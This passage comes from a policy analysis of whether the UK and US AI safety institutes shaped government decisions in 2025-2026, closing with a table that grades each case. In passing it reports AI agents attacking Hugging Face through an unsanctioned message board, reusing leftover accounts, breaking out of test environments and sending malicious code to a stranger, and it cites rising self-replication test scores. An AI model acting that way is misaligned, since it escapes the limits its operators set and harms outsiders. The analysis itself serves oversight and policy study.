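The case that AISI has influenced British security officials is slightly stronger. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), so its results almost certainly inform the agency's view of AI. In *Cyber chief*, NCSC warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations with old weaknesses that AI can now find, and it calls for urgent investment. The forecast is consistent with AISI's measurements, but NCSC also has plenty of its own evidence from the attacks it handles every week, and it was telling organizations to fix old systems long before AI could break into them.

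In June 2026, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, following the Commerce Department's concerns about their safeguards. This was the toughest known government action against a frontier model that year. No published finding indicates that a CAISI test led to the decision, although CAISI is part of the department and tests safeguards. The department could equally have relied on another agency, outside researchers or Anthropic.

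### Testing what the government buys

CAISI can also affect decisions more directly, through federal purchasing. By the end of March 2026 it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. NIST says the aim is to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a service that lets federal agencies use AI models from several companies.

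One of the institutes' main problems is that they have no power over developers. Procurement avoids this because a customer can demand a test without a statute. If the General Services Administration declines to offer a model until CAISI has checked how easily hidden instructions can hijack it, the developer can cooperate or lose the business. The finding also reaches someone with a specific choice to make, which is rare for the institutes' work. A test result showing that one model leaks data twice as often as another is immediately useful to a buyer, but much less so to a cabinet minister.

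Procurement checks happen when the government is choosing a product, and by then most models will already be public. A buyer of office software also has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, so procurement encourages testing for reliability and data security more than for the dangers that led governments to set up the institutes.

So far there is no public example of an agency rejecting, delaying or limiting a purchase because of a CAISI result. The agreement shows that another part of government wants CAISI's help, but without such an example, the claim that CAISI influences purchases is unsupported.

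### Burnham's promise at the UN

On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work toward principles and standards to ensure that companies develop the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. On 12 October the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which it describes as part of delivering the Prime Minister's commitment. The paper draws on three years of testing and argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model.

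The paper came 20 days after the speech, so it can't have caused the commitment. The institute carried out a decision the minister had already made. AISI may have helped to shape the speech, since its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser in the middle of the year. But because one person held both jobs, an outsider can't tell whether any influence came from the institute or from the adviser personally.

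AISI also stated that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with the industry on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. This is a realistic aim for a body without legal powers, and voluntary practices can gain some force over time. An insurer may ask whether a company follows them, a government buyer can write them into a contract, and a judge deciding whether a company was careless may look at what careful companies do. If that happens, the October paper could matter more than any of AISI's test results, though it would take years to find out.

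The developers may also agree to the easy practices and ignore the rest. AISI could check this by asking each company which practices it has adopted and publishing the results a year from now. Nothing in AISI's current agreements would stop it from asking, and a company's refusal to answer would also be informative.

### Guidance written after accidents

Four days later, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published their own advice, which CAISI co-wrote. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it.

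The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The harm can be entirely internal, so an agent breaking into its own company's servers counts. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the guidance treats the resulting actions as instructed and excludes them. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

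Several of the practices seem to respond to the accidents of the previous summer. OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board, and the agencies advise limiting communication between agents to intended channels. In AISI's exercise, later agents had reused accounts that earlier ones left behind, and the agencies recommend that operators discard infrastructure after one use. AISI's agents also had open internet access and no instruction to avoid deceiving people, and the guidance recommends clear rules of engagement and, where possible, a strict list of permitted network destinations.

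The accidents are the most likely reason the guidance appeared when it did, although its introduction refers only to incidents in general, not to a particular accident or a CAISI evaluation. CAISI's testing experience probably shaped some of the advice. For example, one recommended practice is to build security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, which CAISI's staff had seen models do in their own tests.

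Organizations may not follow the guidance. The final practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but both are voluntary. A company that wants to hide an embarrassing incident can ignore them without legal penalty, which is why British MPs want incident reporting to be mandatory.

### The British law that has not arrived

The clearest case of evidence not leading to a decision is Britain's lack of a law on frontier AI. The government first promised one in July 2024. Since then AISI has reported rapidly growing hacking abilities, weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and models that attack real people during tests. In a letter that the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, AISI's directors added a general warning about control. There was still no bill at the start of December.

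*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that presents itself as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. AISI's findings can help ministers choose which risks to address, but not decide how much economic growth to give up for safety or how far to antagonise the US government. Disagreements over such questions can delay a bill however good the evidence is.

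The closest example to legislation is a cyber security bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to raise standards for essential services and their suppliers. On 12 October, ministers promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. They also promised to look at how organizations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the NCSC are working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and both put their names to the announcement.

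Because AISI was involved, it plausibly influenced the changes, particularly the inclusion of loss of control, which a cyber bill might easily have left out. But the ministers promised only to explore the changes. The bill concerns essential services and their suppliers, so even an amendment requiring a hospital's AI supplier to report a near miss would not give AISI access to a model before release.

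Parliament has become impatient with the state of AI regulation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, including no agreed risk thresholds, weak protection for whistleblowers, and too few safeguards on the irreversible release of open-weight models. It recommended five approaches at once, among them a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. On 4 December Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, called for urgent regulation, according to PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

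The dates and stated reasons for these calls suggest that they were mostly not a delayed effect of AISI's warnings. The business committee published its report 11 days before the date on the AISI directors' letter. The human rights committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, and its examples included sexualized deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, which AISI doesn't generally test for. Onwurah spoke five days after the letter, but in response to warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption. Those warnings followed discoveries that AI companies had made and reported to governments.

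### What else could have moved governments

Incidents are the most serious rival explanation, and the order of events offers a rough test of it. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that some of the abilities a model would need to escape human control were improving. On its tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself, success rates had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These findings gave the British government reason to start preparing for uncontrolled agents that winter. Its announcement on AI loss of control came ten months later, less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

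The comparison is imperfect, because policy takes time and officials may have been working on the subject since the winter. But MPs also cited incidents as their reason. Onwurah questioned voluntary commitments "in light of this incident" in a September letter published by the House of Commons. The business committee wrote that agents breaking out of test environments and entering government systems had damaged public trust.

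Some of the incidents happened during evaluations, including the Hugging Face attack and AISI's accident with Mythos 5, so testing influenced governments in a way nobody intended. A busy minister can easily put aside a 60% score on a self-replication test, but not the news that a model sent malicious code to a named stranger, so AISI's accident may have influenced policy on AI agents more than any score it has published.

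Warnings from people in the industry are another explanation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) attributes the inquiry's timing to whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from senior security officials. The first session began with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of the companies then answered them, and AISI appeared on the last panel, alongside senior officials. The order of witnesses doesn't measure influence, but it suggests what had caught the committee's attention. In its report, the committee quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, on the danger from hostile groups.

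The influence of security agencies is harder to separate from that of the institutes. If the NCSC warns a minister about AI attacks partly because of AISI's tests, AISI has influenced the minister but will get no credit for it. The same problem arises with the companies, since something AISI found may alarm a safety researcher at OpenAI. AISI is therefore probably responsible for some of the influence attributed to others, though there is no way to tell how much.

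In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood come together, often briefly after a crisis. A crisis explains when a government acts much better than it explains what the government does, which depends on whose proposals are ready. The institutes seem to have had little effect on the timing of government action in 2026 and probably more on its content, such as the technical advice on containing agents. This is less influence than the institutes' founders imagined, since they hoped testing would let governments act before an accident.

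The institutes had no obvious influence on some of the year's agreements. The White House and leading developers negotiated a Joint Commitment on audits and internal controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation that leaves other questions open. In Britain, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development. According to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, negotiations began after King Charles invited people to a meeting at a Scottish country house, and a foundation concerned with British and American relations drafted the text. The companies signed within two months of the invitation. This suggests that technical evidence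 is often unnecessary for an agreement that requires little of its signatories, though the comparison with the institutes' work isn't quite fair because the companies may have found general principles easier to accept than an outside test.

### Do the institutes take the place of regulation?

The institutes may also have influenced governments by making it easier not to regulate. A minister under pressure to regulate can point to an institute's more than 100 technical staff and world-leading testing program, and postpone the question of binding rules. Taylor raised a similar doubt in the headline of an October article, asking whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

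At least one exchange fits the criticism closely. In October 2025, the government answered a House of Lords question about AISI's lack of binding powers partly by describing the institute's research. The human rights committee's findings also fit, though less closely. The committee credited the government with important steps on national security but found large gaps elsewhere, so AISI's visible work on one kind of risk may have made the overall situation look better than it was.

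Defenders of the institutes reply that any regulator would need the testing expertise they have built. If Parliament gave a new body the power to stop a release, that body would have to decide within weeks whether a developer's safety evidence was good enough. Without its own testers, it would mostly have to take the developer's word. In 2023 almost nobody in the civil service could have done this work. The committee that listed the ten gaps also called AISI's work "invaluable" and asked the government to protect and strengthen it.

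The reply is right about the value of the capacity, and it was a complete answer in 2024, when AISI was still hiring its first teams. It is less convincing now because the testers, software and experience exist, and what is missing is a political decision. Some of the capacity also depends on cooperation that a law might reduce, so AISI might not do as well with reluctant companies as it has with willing ones.

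The criticism would be more damaging if ministers would have legislated sooner without AISI, but there is little sign of that. Without a testing institute, the government would still have worried about growth and American reactions, and it would have known much less about the models. The fair complaint is therefore mainly about how ministers use AISI. They could answer it by publishing a formal response to each major finding, stating what they will do or why they will do nothing. Governments already have to respond to parliamentary committee reports, usually within two months. The same rule for AISI would put refusals on the record and make its influence much easier to judge in future.

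### The cases graded

| Decision | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fixes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI credits CAISI and says it fixed them within one business day | Shown |
| Anthropic restructures part of its safeguards, 2025 | Anthropic credits testing by CAISI and AISI | Shown |
| Developers strengthen safeguards in general | Jailbreaking one model took 40 times the effort of another, but developers had other reasons to improve | Plausible |
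| A developer delays or cancels a release | No public case | Unsupported |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Followed AISI's test of Mythos Preview, but officials had closer sources | Plausible |
| US export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | CAISI belongs to the department that raised concerns, but no finding is public | Unsupported |
| Federal purchases of AI through USAi | CAISI has an agreement to support testing, but no known purchase changed | Unsupported so far |
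| Burnham's UN commitment, September 2026 | AISI had close ties to the Prime Minister, but its paper came afterward | Plausible |
| US guidance on AI incidents, October 2026 | CAISI helped write it, but the summer's accidents are the likelier prompt | Plausible for the content |
| British plans to cover AI incidents under the cyber bill | AISI joined the announcement, which followed several incidents | Plausible |
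| A British law on frontier AI | Promised in July 2024, with no bill by December 2026 | No effect visible |
| The Joint Commitment and the Dumfries House Principles | Companies negotiated them through the White House and a private foundation | Unsupported |
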